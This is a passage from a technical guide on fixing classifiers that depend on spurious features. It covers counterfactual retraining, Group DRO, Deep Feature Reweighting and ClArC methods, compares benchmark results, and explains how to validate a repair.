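SPIRE's edits can introduce new spurious cues. When two objects rarely occur together, as with ties and cats, the version for balanced classes evens out the groups but puts every grey box in an image without the main object. For scenes, some edits can't change the class, since covering an aeroplane doesn't turn a runway into a street. SPIRE instead removes the spurious object wherever it is present and adds it everywhere else, so the traces of editing predict the class.

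### How well SPIRE works

Plumb and colleagues scored the repairs by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. They estimated it for the original data and for a balanced distribution in which the spurious object doesn't help predict the main one. They also measured the recall gap, the difference in the model's accuracy on images of the main object with and without the spurious one.

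| Task | Balanced data, before | Balanced data, after | Original data, before | Original data, after | Change in recall gap, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 29 patterns | 46.2 | 47.3 | 64.1 | 63.7 | −14 |
| Runway or street, aeroplanes | 48.9 | 83.2 | 95.0 | 92.8 | −82 |
| Skin lesions, coloured stickers | 71.0 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 78.8 | −21 |

SPIRE greatly improved the runway classifier, which had relied heavily on aeroplanes, even though traces of editing predicted the class. Across the 29 COCO patterns, the average gain was only 1.1 points, and most of the recall gap remained. The skin lesion result is less certain because the researchers had too few malignant images with stickers and had to use edited ones for the evaluation. In the other two tasks, they measured final accuracy only on unedited photographs so that the model couldn't score well by recognising the edits.

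They also tested the repaired COCO model, without further training, on two collections of objects in unusual settings. Average precision rose from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel and from 20.3 to 20.7 on SpatialSense. The improvement on UnRel is encouraging because those photographs come from a different source.

Plumb and colleagues point out that a smaller gap is not always an improvement, because a repair could close it by making the model worse on the images it used to get right. They also note that a repair may not be worth its drawbacks if the model will only be used on data with the same correlation.

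### Training on the wrong labels

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, deliberately train a network on counterfactuals whose labels may be wrong. They first train an ordinary classifier on Waterbirds. For each photograph, they pick one of the two classes at random and search for a counterfactual that the classifier assigns to that class. They then train a separate network on the counterfactuals alone, labelled with the randomly picked classes, so a landbird with a few altered pixels may be labelled a waterbird. They test this network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

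Their explainer searches for

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + \gamma L(x', \tilde{y}) - \tau\, \hat{q}(x', \tilde{y}) + \beta \|x' - x\|_0$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the randomly drawn class. The loss $L$ falls as the classifier becomes more confident in that class, and $\hat{q}$ estimates how typical the image is of it. The last term counts the changed values, so it favours changes to few pixels. The results for Waterbirds, in per cent:

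| Training images | Test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 87.6 | 65.0 |
| Adversarial examples, Euclidean limit | 86.1 | 56.6 |
| Adversarial examples, limit per pixel | 86.0 | 61.7 |
| Counterfactuals in the style of Wachter and colleagues | 88.6 | 63.0 |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5 | 76.1 |

Retraining on plausible counterfactuals raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points compared with ordinary training and lowered overall accuracy by about one point. Sadiku and colleagues also tested pictures of big and small dogs, in which size was correlated with background. They claim an advantage on these pictures over the adversarial examples but not over ordinary training.

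It seems odd that this works at all. The explanation is that the classes are random, so neither the original bird nor the original background predicts the label. Only the changes made by the explainer do, and the new network has to learn from those. (The paper's formal definition requires the new class to differ from the true one. With two classes, the original bird would then always point to the wrong label, so the explanation depends on the random draw used in the experiments.)

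It is less clear why the changes should teach the network more about birds than about backgrounds. The penalty on changed pixels may be the reason. Repainting a background changes many pixels, so the explainer probably makes smaller changes, some of them on the bird. If so, the bias toward small features is useful here, although it makes an explainer poor at exposing a background shortcut. The paper's heatmaps fit this account, since they concentrate more on the animals for the network trained on plausible counterfactuals.

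Sadiku and colleagues' method is consistent with the labelling rule because the two apply to different training sets. CFKD adds the counterfactuals to the original data, where a false counterfactual with a new label would reinforce the shortcut, as in the table of watermarks. Sadiku and colleagues discard the original data and scramble the labels, which removes the old correlation before training starts.

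Their approach needs a classifier that has learned something about the task. If the smile classifier relied only on the watermark, every counterfactual would have a watermark that matched its randomly drawn label, but the mouth would match the label only about half the time. The new network would therefore learn only the watermark. The ordinary classifiers in these experiments got about 65% of the worst group right, so they had learned a good deal about the animals. For a classifier that gets only 9% of the worst group right, like the one for Camelyon17, training on induced labels could make the problem worse.

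### Counterfactual training data for text

People wrote the first counterfactual training sets for text by hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowdworkers to rewrite film reviews and sentence pairs with as few changes as possible so that a different label became correct. The rewrites are true counterfactuals, so they get the new label. The researchers hoped a classifier would learn to ignore the words the crowdworkers left unchanged, because those words now appeared under both labels.

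That can backfire when the edits cover only a few features. Joshi and He (2021) examine this problem in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. For example, a dataset might have 100 film reviews that contain the phrase "I kept checking my watch", 90 of them negative. If crowdworkers reverse the sentiment of each review by changing its adjectives but overlook the phrase, the enlarged dataset has 100 negative and 100 positive reviews with the phrase. A classifier trained on this dataset learns that the phrase doesn't predict sentiment, even though it is a good sign that the reviewer was bored.

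The edits can also strengthen a spurious correlation. The quickest way to turn an entailment into a contradiction is to insert "not". If most crowdworkers do that, negation becomes an even better predictor of contradiction than in the original data. Both problems come from the crowdworkers' habits, so collecting more edits of the same kind doesn't solve them.

Results with such data have been mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested training on counterfactual edits of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI. Adding counterfactuals improved performance on data from other sources, but adding about as many ordinary examples worked just as well. The improvement was associated with a greater variety of word sequences in the training data. The counterfactuals could also make models less robust on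 difficult test examples. According to the paper, if an edit takes as long to write as a new example, there is no obvious value in paying crowdworkers for edits as training data, though edits are still valuable for testing.

Retraining may work better when the counterfactuals are edited more freely. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a study of film-review sentiment, used a language model to write counterfactuals that could depart further from the original reviews. Classifiers trained on them beat those trained on the crowdworkers' edits on most test sets from other sources. Classifiers trained on the crowdworkers' edits did better on tests that people had written in the same way, perhaps because the training and test texts were similar. These results fit the idea that a wider range of changes helps, although the language model and the crowdworkers differed in more than how freely they edited.

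Generic rewriting is an indirect fix for a developer who has already identified a spurious feature. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) suggests that some features would require counterfactuals that control for one specific feature. Language models have since made such edits easy to make, as in the reward model repairs by Bharadwaj and colleagues and by He and colleagues. The SNLI result is still a reason for caution about these repairs, and part of the improvement in He and colleagues' reward models came from ordinary preference data.

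### Faults that retraining can introduce

If a developer covers people with grey boxes only in pictures that contain a racket, every grey box in the training data appears with a racket, and a model can learn to predict rackets from the boxes. Where possible, SPIRE avoids this by adding the boxes equally often to both classes.

Balancing the traces between the classes may not be enough. In the watermark example with 980 false counterfactuals, half of the generated images show a smile, but a classifier could still follow the watermark in real photographs and do the opposite in generated ones. It would misclassify only the 20 real photographs in the small groups, so it would reach 99% accuracy on the training data without using the mouth. On real test photographs with balanced groups, it would score 50%. CFKD's classifiers can't have relied on such a rule alone, because they improved on test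 data that the explainer had not altered. One precaution is to run the original photographs through the generator too, without requesting a change, and train on those versions so that every training image carries the same traces.

More realistic edits are not necessarily better for training. Plumb and colleagues tried filling the holes left by their edits with plausible content, but found grey boxes more effective. Using the same editor for training and testing, as in the RoentMod study, is another risk.

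**Wrong labels.** A moderate number of random labelling mistakes does little damage to the balance of the groups. If the teacher mistakes 98 of the 980 false watermark counterfactuals for true ones and gives them the new label, the share of smiling faces among those with a bold watermark falls from 98% to 54%, compared with 49.5% if there were no mistakes. In *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), which trained models to match images with captions, removing the counterfactuals that people had judged mislabelled made little difference to performance.

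Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If a teacher takes every enlarged follicle for a growing one and the images go into the training data with that label, the retrained classifier will rely on size even more. Mistaking a true counterfactual for a false one also does more harm than the reverse. It puts a face that has stopped smiling into the "smiling" class, which is how the random teacher ruined its model, while the reverse mistake just wastes an image if CFKD discards true counterfactuals. When the teacher can't decide, it is safer to leave the image out or give it a label between 0 and 1, as Cooke and colleagues did with their synthetic X-rays.

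**Lost task features.** An edit that removes the spurious feature may also damage the task feature. A grey box over a tennis player can hide the racket, so SPIRE avoids covering the main object or pasting anything over it. This is only possible when the two objects don't overlap. If an explainer weakens both the watermark and the smile, the teacher may still see a smile and keep the label. After hundreds of such images, the classifier could learn to label a neutral face "smiling".

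The feature may also be partly legitimate. A person swinging an arm is some evidence of a racket when the racket is blurred, and a repair that makes the model ignore people discards that evidence. The repaired runway classifier lost 2.2 points of average precision on the original data, which is small compared with its gain of 34 points on balanced data. For the 29 COCO patterns, the loss of 0.4 points is larger relative to the gain, which was only 1.1 points.

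## Other repairs, and how to check that a repair worked

A developer who has confirmed a spurious feature can also repair the model without training on counterfactuals. Most of these other repairs depend on labels showing which examples have the feature, and people can add those labels once they can name it. The repairs may change the data, the inputs, how the model trains, or what its hidden layers pass on.

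### Changing the data or the inputs

The most direct repair is to collect the missing examples. For the smile dataset with groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490, that means 480 more smiling faces with a faint watermark and 480 more neutral faces with a bold one. This is feasible when the correlation comes only from how people collected the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives careless web scraping as one such cause. Similarly, if one hospital supplied only healthy slides, the developer can ask it for cancerous ones. Collecting the missing examples takes much more work when the correlation exists in the world. If 2% of waterbird photographs show the bird on land, finding 480 of them requires about 24,000 photographs of waterbirds.

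New examples should come from the same sources as the old ones where possible. If all the extra cancerous slides came from a third hospital, that hospital's colours would become a sign of cancer. Discarding examples until the groups are equal requires no new data, but it would leave only 40 of the 1,000 faces.

Removing a spurious feature from the training images doesn't teach a model to ignore it, as Nauta and colleagues found with coloured patches. Running the same removal program on every image given to the model after deployment is safer, because the model then never receives a patch.

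Dropping an input has the same advantage. The developer might delete a column from a table or crop a watermarked corner out of an image. But the remaining inputs may carry the same information, as postcode does for ethnicity. Rescaling every follicle to the same width would hide its size, but the cells of a small follicle would then look larger, which could reveal it. The small classifier that tests for proxies can check for this too. If it can predict the dropped feature from the remaining inputs, the shortcut is still available, though the main model may not be using it.

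### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so mistakes in a group of 8 cost little next to a group of 392. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. The second term gives small groups extra priority, because a low training loss on a few examples is weak evidence of a low loss on new ones. With $C = 1$, this term adds 0.05 to the loss of a group of 392 examples and 0.35 to the loss of a group of 8. In practice the algorithm learns from all groups at every step, but gives more weight to those with high losses so far.

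A large network can memorise the small groups and bring their training loss close to zero without learning the task. Group DRO therefore needs strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and early stopping. It also needs a group label for every training and validation example.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that the hidden layers already extract the task feature and that the last layer just gives the spurious feature too much weight. The developer retrains only the last layer, using a set with the same number of examples from each group. Only this balanced set needs group labels, but the smallest group limits its size.

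The examples should preferably be ones that were not used to train the network. Delzer and Bender had to take them from the training set, because their comparison gave every repair the same training data. For most of their datasets, this left 8 images per group, or 32 in total. The networks had usually memorised all 32, so the loss was already close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. The follicle data provided 93 images per group, and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly before the repair. Deep Feature Reweighting raised average group accuracy on this dataset by 10 points.

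### P-ClArC

P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) removes the spurious feature from the activations, the numbers that a hidden layer computes for each image. It first needs a direction $v$ for the feature, like the concept vectors of Abid and colleagues. One way to get $v$ is to subtract the average activations of images without the feature from the average for images with it, then scale the result to length 1. Both sets should come from the same class, because if most of the images with a bold watermark also showed smiling people, the difference would include the smile.

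P-ClArC then inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces the activations $a$ with

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top(a - z)$$

where $z$ is the average for images without the feature. After this step, every image has the same value along $v$, so the later layers can't use it to tell images apart. The developer may fine-tune these later layers but has to keep the earlier ones frozen, or the network could learn to represent the feature in a new direction.

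Suppose that one activation measures the smile and another measures the watermark. If $v$ is $(0, 1)$, the projection removes the watermark and leaves the smile unchanged. If $v$ is wrongly estimated as $(0.6, 0.8)$, the projection removes 36% of any difference in the smile activation and leaves 36% of any difference in the watermark activation. Such errors are likely when the direction is estimated from a few images, and Delzer and Bender had only 8 in each small group.

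With P-ClArC, the developer needs feature labels for a representative sample from only one class. But the method applies the same projection to all classes, including any for which the feature is legitimate evidence.

### RR-ClArC

RR-ClArC ("right reason" ClArC) uses the same direction but leaves the activations alone. It fine-tunes the network with a penalty for responding to the feature:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \bigl( \nabla_a [\,m \cdot f(a)\,] \cdot v \bigr)^2$$

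Here $L_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss, and $f(a)$ is what the later layers compute from the activations. The expression in brackets measures how fast the output changes as the activations move along $v$. It is like the paired shift of a targeted edit, but for a tiny edit made inside the network. The vector $m$ has one entry per class, and setting an entry to zero switches off the penalty for that class.

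The added freedom makes RR-ClArC harder to tune. Delzer and Bender tried penalty strengths $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 million and found that small changes in the settings could alter the result drastically. Some runs took more than 200 passes through the data, compared with at most 25 for P-ClArC.

### The comparison by Delzer and Bender

Delzer and Bender tested these four repairs and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) on the follicle data and eight other dataset variants. Each of the eight has 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. Among these eight, the symmetric variants have two small groups of 8 training images each. In the asymmetric ones, the spurious feature is split evenly in one class but has the same value in 98% of the other class's images, which leaves one small group of 8. Each cell gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, on the test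 images, in per cent.

| Data | No repair | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Square, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
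| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
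| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the best average accuracy in six of the nine cases and the second best in two, but it had the best worst-group accuracy in only four. On the symmetric Camelyon17 data, its average accuracy was six points higher than Group DRO's, but its worst-group accuracy was eight points lower. If mistakes matter equally for every patient, the worst-group comparison is more important.

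On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD gained nothing on average, and the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO raised the same group to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause. Some counterfactuals changed the cells and others changed the colour cast. They looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, but neither is a pathologist. An extensive search for better settings would have taken too much computing time. They generated four counterfactuals per image, so 1,000 images would need 4,000, which would take more than two days at the speed that Bender, Kunz and colleagues measured for SCE.

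### Group labels from clustered heatmaps

In that table, every method except CFKD used the true group labels, which developers rarely have. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which groups images by their heatmaps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image, or a map of which activations in a hidden layer mattered.
2. Link each map to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between more similar ones.
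3. Use the links to place the maps in a space with few dimensions, where similar ones lie close together.
4. Find the clusters, look at examples from each, and decide which decision strategy the cluster represents.

In a set of handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, SpRAy puts the images that the model recognises by colour in one cluster and those it recognises by shape in another. The second cluster contains the images without the shortcut, so the clusters serve as labels for whether an image has the shortcut.

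SpRAy worked very well for the Square data, where the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. It did much worse on the symmetric smile data. Of 30 neutral faces that it assigned to the group with a bold watermark, only 6 belonged there. It gave no usable labels for blond hair, where the spurious feature is sex. Clustering algorithms almost never found the right groups, so Delzer and Bender outlined the clusters by hand on a plot. They also knew which groups they were looking for, and doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their labels.

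Five of the nine variants had labels good enough to use. With four repairs each, that gives 20 results to compare with the earlier ones. Average group accuracy was lower with SpRAy's labels in 14, higher in five and the same in one. RR-ClArC lost the most accuracy. Its average on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%, while P-ClArC still improved every model.

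Some of SpRAy's failures would interest a developer who isn't looking for a particular spurious feature. In the Camelyon17 data, it separated out a few images with a black bar across them, all of healthy tissue. In the blond-hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour. These may be further spurious features, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to test them. UNMASK's rules for text avoid this clustering, but only because a program can check for a word or count its occurrences.

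### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison is not independent evidence for CFKD. Bender developed the method, and both people who wrote the comparison also co-wrote the 2025 paper on it. The two papers share five datasets and report identical average group accuracies on all five for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC, and on four of the five for RR-ClArC. These results appear to come from the same runs.

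Deep Feature Reweighting is the exception. It scored 71.9% on symmetric Camelyon17 and 73.3% on the follicles in the 2025 paper, but 63.2% and 82.7% in the comparison. Differences of about nine points between two papers from the same group suggest that a lead of two or three points means little.

The repairs also received different help. CFKD had its oracle teacher, which also guided when to stop training, and the other repairs had true group labels. It's hard to say which helped more. A human expert in the oracle's place would make different mistakes, and Delzer and Bender assume that an expert would be accurate but don't test it.

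Other choices put the older repairs at a disadvantage. Deep Feature Reweighting had no unseen images, and Group DRO started from a network that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally train with it from the start. But P-ClArC and RR-ClArC had their settings tuned extensively, while CFKD ran mostly on its defaults.

Delzer and Bender cite independent benchmarks of older repairs, with mixed results. In some, ordinary training did as well as the best repair. As far as Delzer and Bender know, those benchmarks include neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC. Work by other researchers supports the two older methods, Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting, when the small groups have more examples. Cohen and colleagues found that a Waterbirds classifier trained with Group DRO relied less on the background and was much more accurate than an ordinary one. Ravuru and Srivastava got the best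 worst-group accuracy on toxic comments with Deep Feature Reweighting. The comparison is therefore better evidence about what happens with 8 examples per group than about which repair is best in general.

### Why two validation images can't select a model

Most repairs have settings, and developers usually choose them by trying several and keeping the model with the best validation score. In the symmetric variants, the two small groups have two validation images each, so misclassifying one of these images lowers average group accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for an image in one of the large groups.

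A bad repair that gets 40% of the images in each small group right has a 2.6% chance of classifying all four validation images correctly. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender searched over 13 positions in the network, two classes and two ways of computing the direction, which makes 52 combinations. If all 52 were equally bad and made unrelated errors, there would be a 74% chance that at least one got all four images right. A good repair that is right 90% of the time has a 34% chance of getting at least one of the four wrong, and would then score below that bad repair. Models repaired from the same network make related errors, so the real figures will differ, but searching more combinations still makes it more likely that a bad repair gets a perfect score by chance.

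The settings with the highest validation accuracy did not always have the highest test accuracy. For the asymmetric blond-hair data, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC acted early in the network, but test accuracy was highest when it acted in the middle. With SpRAy's labels on the smile data, the RR-ClArC model with the highest validation accuracy scored 57.0% on the test images, while the model ranked twelfth would have scored about as well as the best model with true labels. Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting were probably less affected because they have fewer settings.

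If a model classifies both images correctly in a group of two, the 95% interval for its true accuracy on that group still runs from about 16% to 100%. If the true accuracy is near 80%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 images per group, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 250. A developer who doesn't have that many images should choose the settings in advance or try only a few.

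The developer can also use targeted edits to choose a model. They can add the watermark to validation images that lack it, remove it from those that have it, and measure accuracy on both the originals and the edited versions. With 200 validation images, this gives each small group about 100 images. But the chosen model may only be good at ignoring edits made by that tool, so the final check needs real images.

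### Group accuracies on data without the correlation

The first check after a repair is to compare each group's accuracy before and after, on test data not used for training or choosing settings. Average accuracy can rise while accuracy in the worst group falls. On the symmetric smile data, for example, Group DRO raised the average from 51.3% to 56.3%, but the worst group fell from 7.3% to 4.8%.

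The large groups need checking too. On the Square data, the model repaired with Group DRO classified about half of the small groups correctly, up from almost none, but became less accurate on the large ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common each group is where the model is used. If a repair raises accuracy by 40 points for a group that makes up 2% of patients and lowers it by one point for the other 98%, overall accuracy falls by about 0.2 points, which a developer may well accept.

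If the correlation exists in every natural dataset, the developer can build a test set with equal numbers from each group, even if that leaves only a few hundred examples. Data from another hospital can share the shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues found with patient positioning in X-rays, so the developer still needs to count the examples in each group when using a new source.

### Repeating the targeted edit

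The second check is to repeat the edit that confirmed the fault, in both directions and with the same sham edits. This is particularly important for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, because both act on an estimated direction. If the estimate is wrong, RR-ClArC's penalty can drop to zero while the model still responds to the watermark. Editing the watermark in the image reveals that response, because the edit doesn't depend on the estimate.

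Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, turns such an edit into a bound on the error rate. The bound covers the original data, the successfully edited data, and any mixture of the two. Leaving out the margins for sampling error, it is

$$\text{error} \le \text{error on the original data} + \frac{\text{flip rate on accepted edits}}{1 - \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that damaged the task feature, estimated from an audit. With an error rate of 5%, a flip rate of 4% and a limit of 10%, the bound is 9.4%. The margins matter, though. With 1,000 labelled examples and 1,000 edits, they raise the bound to 19% at 95% confidence.

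The bound also assumes that the edits that pass the check are typical of the data. It doesn't cover features that nobody edited or a population in which the correlation is reversed.

### Generating fresh counterfactuals

The third check is to rerun the explainer on the repaired model, with the same inputs and settings, and tally which changes now flip its predictions. The explainer made the old counterfactuals to flip the old model, so they can't show what the repaired model has started to rely on.

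*Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) gives a simple format for the tally, a table that lists each kind of image segment with the share of images in which changing it flips the prediction. In one of its tables for a horse classifier, changing trees flips the prediction in 5.3% of images and changing grass in 4.6%, but changing the horse itself does so in only 2.9%. By comparing tables from before and after the repair, the developer can see whether the share for "watermark" has dropped and whether the share for anything else unrelated to the task has risen.

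If the total number of flips drops after a repair, the model may be more robust, or the repair may have made its output so flat that the explainer's search gets stuck, as happened to SCE without its smoothed copy. Checking whether changes to the task feature still flip predictions helps to tell these apart. A good smile classifier, for example, should still change its prediction when the mouth changes.

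### When another spurious feature takes over

A model repaired to ignore one spurious feature may rely on another instead. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background and the object each match the car type in 95% of images. They match independently, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of images.

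Worst-group accuracy is usually the accuracy on that rarest group, and it can stay the same when accuracy on the others changes. Li and colleagues therefore measure separately how far accuracy falls when only the background is misleading, when only the object is, and when both are. They report that methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut often increase reliance on another.

They also found a real case in ImageNet. Many of its training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark, but none of its validation images of cartons do, so ordinary validation can't show that a model uses the watermark. When they added a watermark to every validation image, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Training on images with altered textures, which is meant to repair a different shortcut, made the watermark problem worse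 by one measure and better by the other. Accuracy on cartons rose more, by 52 points, but overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the standard network.

Alavi offers an explanation for some of these cases, using a linear model that adds up the evidence from each feature. A feature's evidence is positive if it matches the true class and negative if it points to the wrong class, and the prediction is right if the sum is above zero. Suppose the size of the evidence is 2 for the car, 2.5 for the background and 1 for the object. A successful repair sets a feature's evidence to zero.

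| Image | No repair | Object repaired | Background repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing misleading | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Only the background misleading | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Only the object misleading | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Both misleading | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Repairing the object makes the model fail when only the background is misleading, because the object no longer helps the car outweigh the background. The worst case improves from −1.5 to −0.5, but the model still gets it wrong. Repairing the background fixes every group, even though the model still uses the object. It therefore makes sense to start with the feature that has the largest effect.

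The weight of the background is 2.5 before and after the object's repair, so the gap has widened without the model relying more on the background. A targeted edit can distinguish a wider gap from greater reliance. Switching the background from matching to misleading lowers the logit by 5 both before and after the repair. An ordinary image goes from 5.5 to 0.5 before the repair and from 4.5 to −0.5 afterwards, so the edit flips the prediction only after the repair. If the flip rate rises but the paired shift in logits doesn't, the model has lost evidence that offset the second feature, here the background. If both rise, the model has come to depend more on that feature.

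Alavi's simulations closely match this arithmetic, and neural networks trained on real and synthetic images show signs of a similar pattern. The match was much poorer when only half of the training images were edited, because the repaired feature kept some of its weight. Real networks can also shift their reliance from one feature to another. In *MiMu* (2025), models trained on images with a background shortcut did worst, and those trained with a watermark shortcut did better. Models trained with both shortcuts came in between, apparently because they relied partly on the watermark instead of the background. Removing the watermark might therefore make them rely more on the background again.

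To detect a replacement, a developer should measure the paired shifts of all suspected features before and after the repair, including those that seemed too small to matter. An explainer that can lock the repaired feature, such as SCE, helps find new suspect features. Alavi suggests repairing features in turn until no edit moves the logit more than a sham edit does. Stopping when no edit flips a prediction is riskier, because two features that are harmless individually can still outweigh the task feature together.

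In the same model, the share of faulty edits a repair can tolerate depends on how many spurious features remain. Suppose the developer retrains on edited images, and the faulty edits removed the task feature but kept the label. If the task feature matches the label 95% of the time and one unrepaired feature matches it 90% of the time, every group is still classified correctly only if fewer than 5.6% of the edits are faulty. If no unrepaired feature is left, the limit is 50%. The edits for the first repair therefore need the most careful checking, because the most spurious features remain then.

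### Choosing a repair

The table below follows mainly from what each repair needs, and only partly from direct comparisons.

| Situation | Repair to try first | What it needs | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correlation comes from how the data was collected, and more data is available | Collect examples for the small groups | The feature's value at the time of collection | A new source that brings its own correlation |
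| A column or image region carries nothing relevant to the task | Drop it in training and in use | Nothing further | Other inputs that carry the same information |
| The small groups have hundreds of examples | Group DRO | Group labels for all training and validation data | Memorised small groups, losses in the large ones |
| The network already represents the task feature, and unseen examples from every group are available | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group labels for the balanced set only | A balanced set that is too small |
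| The feature is simple and there is little time or computing power | P-ClArC | Feature labels for a sample from one class | A direction that includes part of the task feature |
| The feature is spurious for some classes and legitimate for others | RR-ClArC | The same labels, plus enough validation data to tune it | Results that change with small changes in the settings |
| An editor can add and remove the feature cleanly | Balanced edits, as in SPIRE | A way to locate the feature | Traces of the editor |
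| The small groups are empty or nearly so | CFKD | An explainer that can change the feature, and a reliable teacher | Counterfactuals that nobody can judge |
| The model uses several spurious features | Repair the one with the largest paired shift first, then measure again | An edit for each feature | Groups in which one feature was making up for another |
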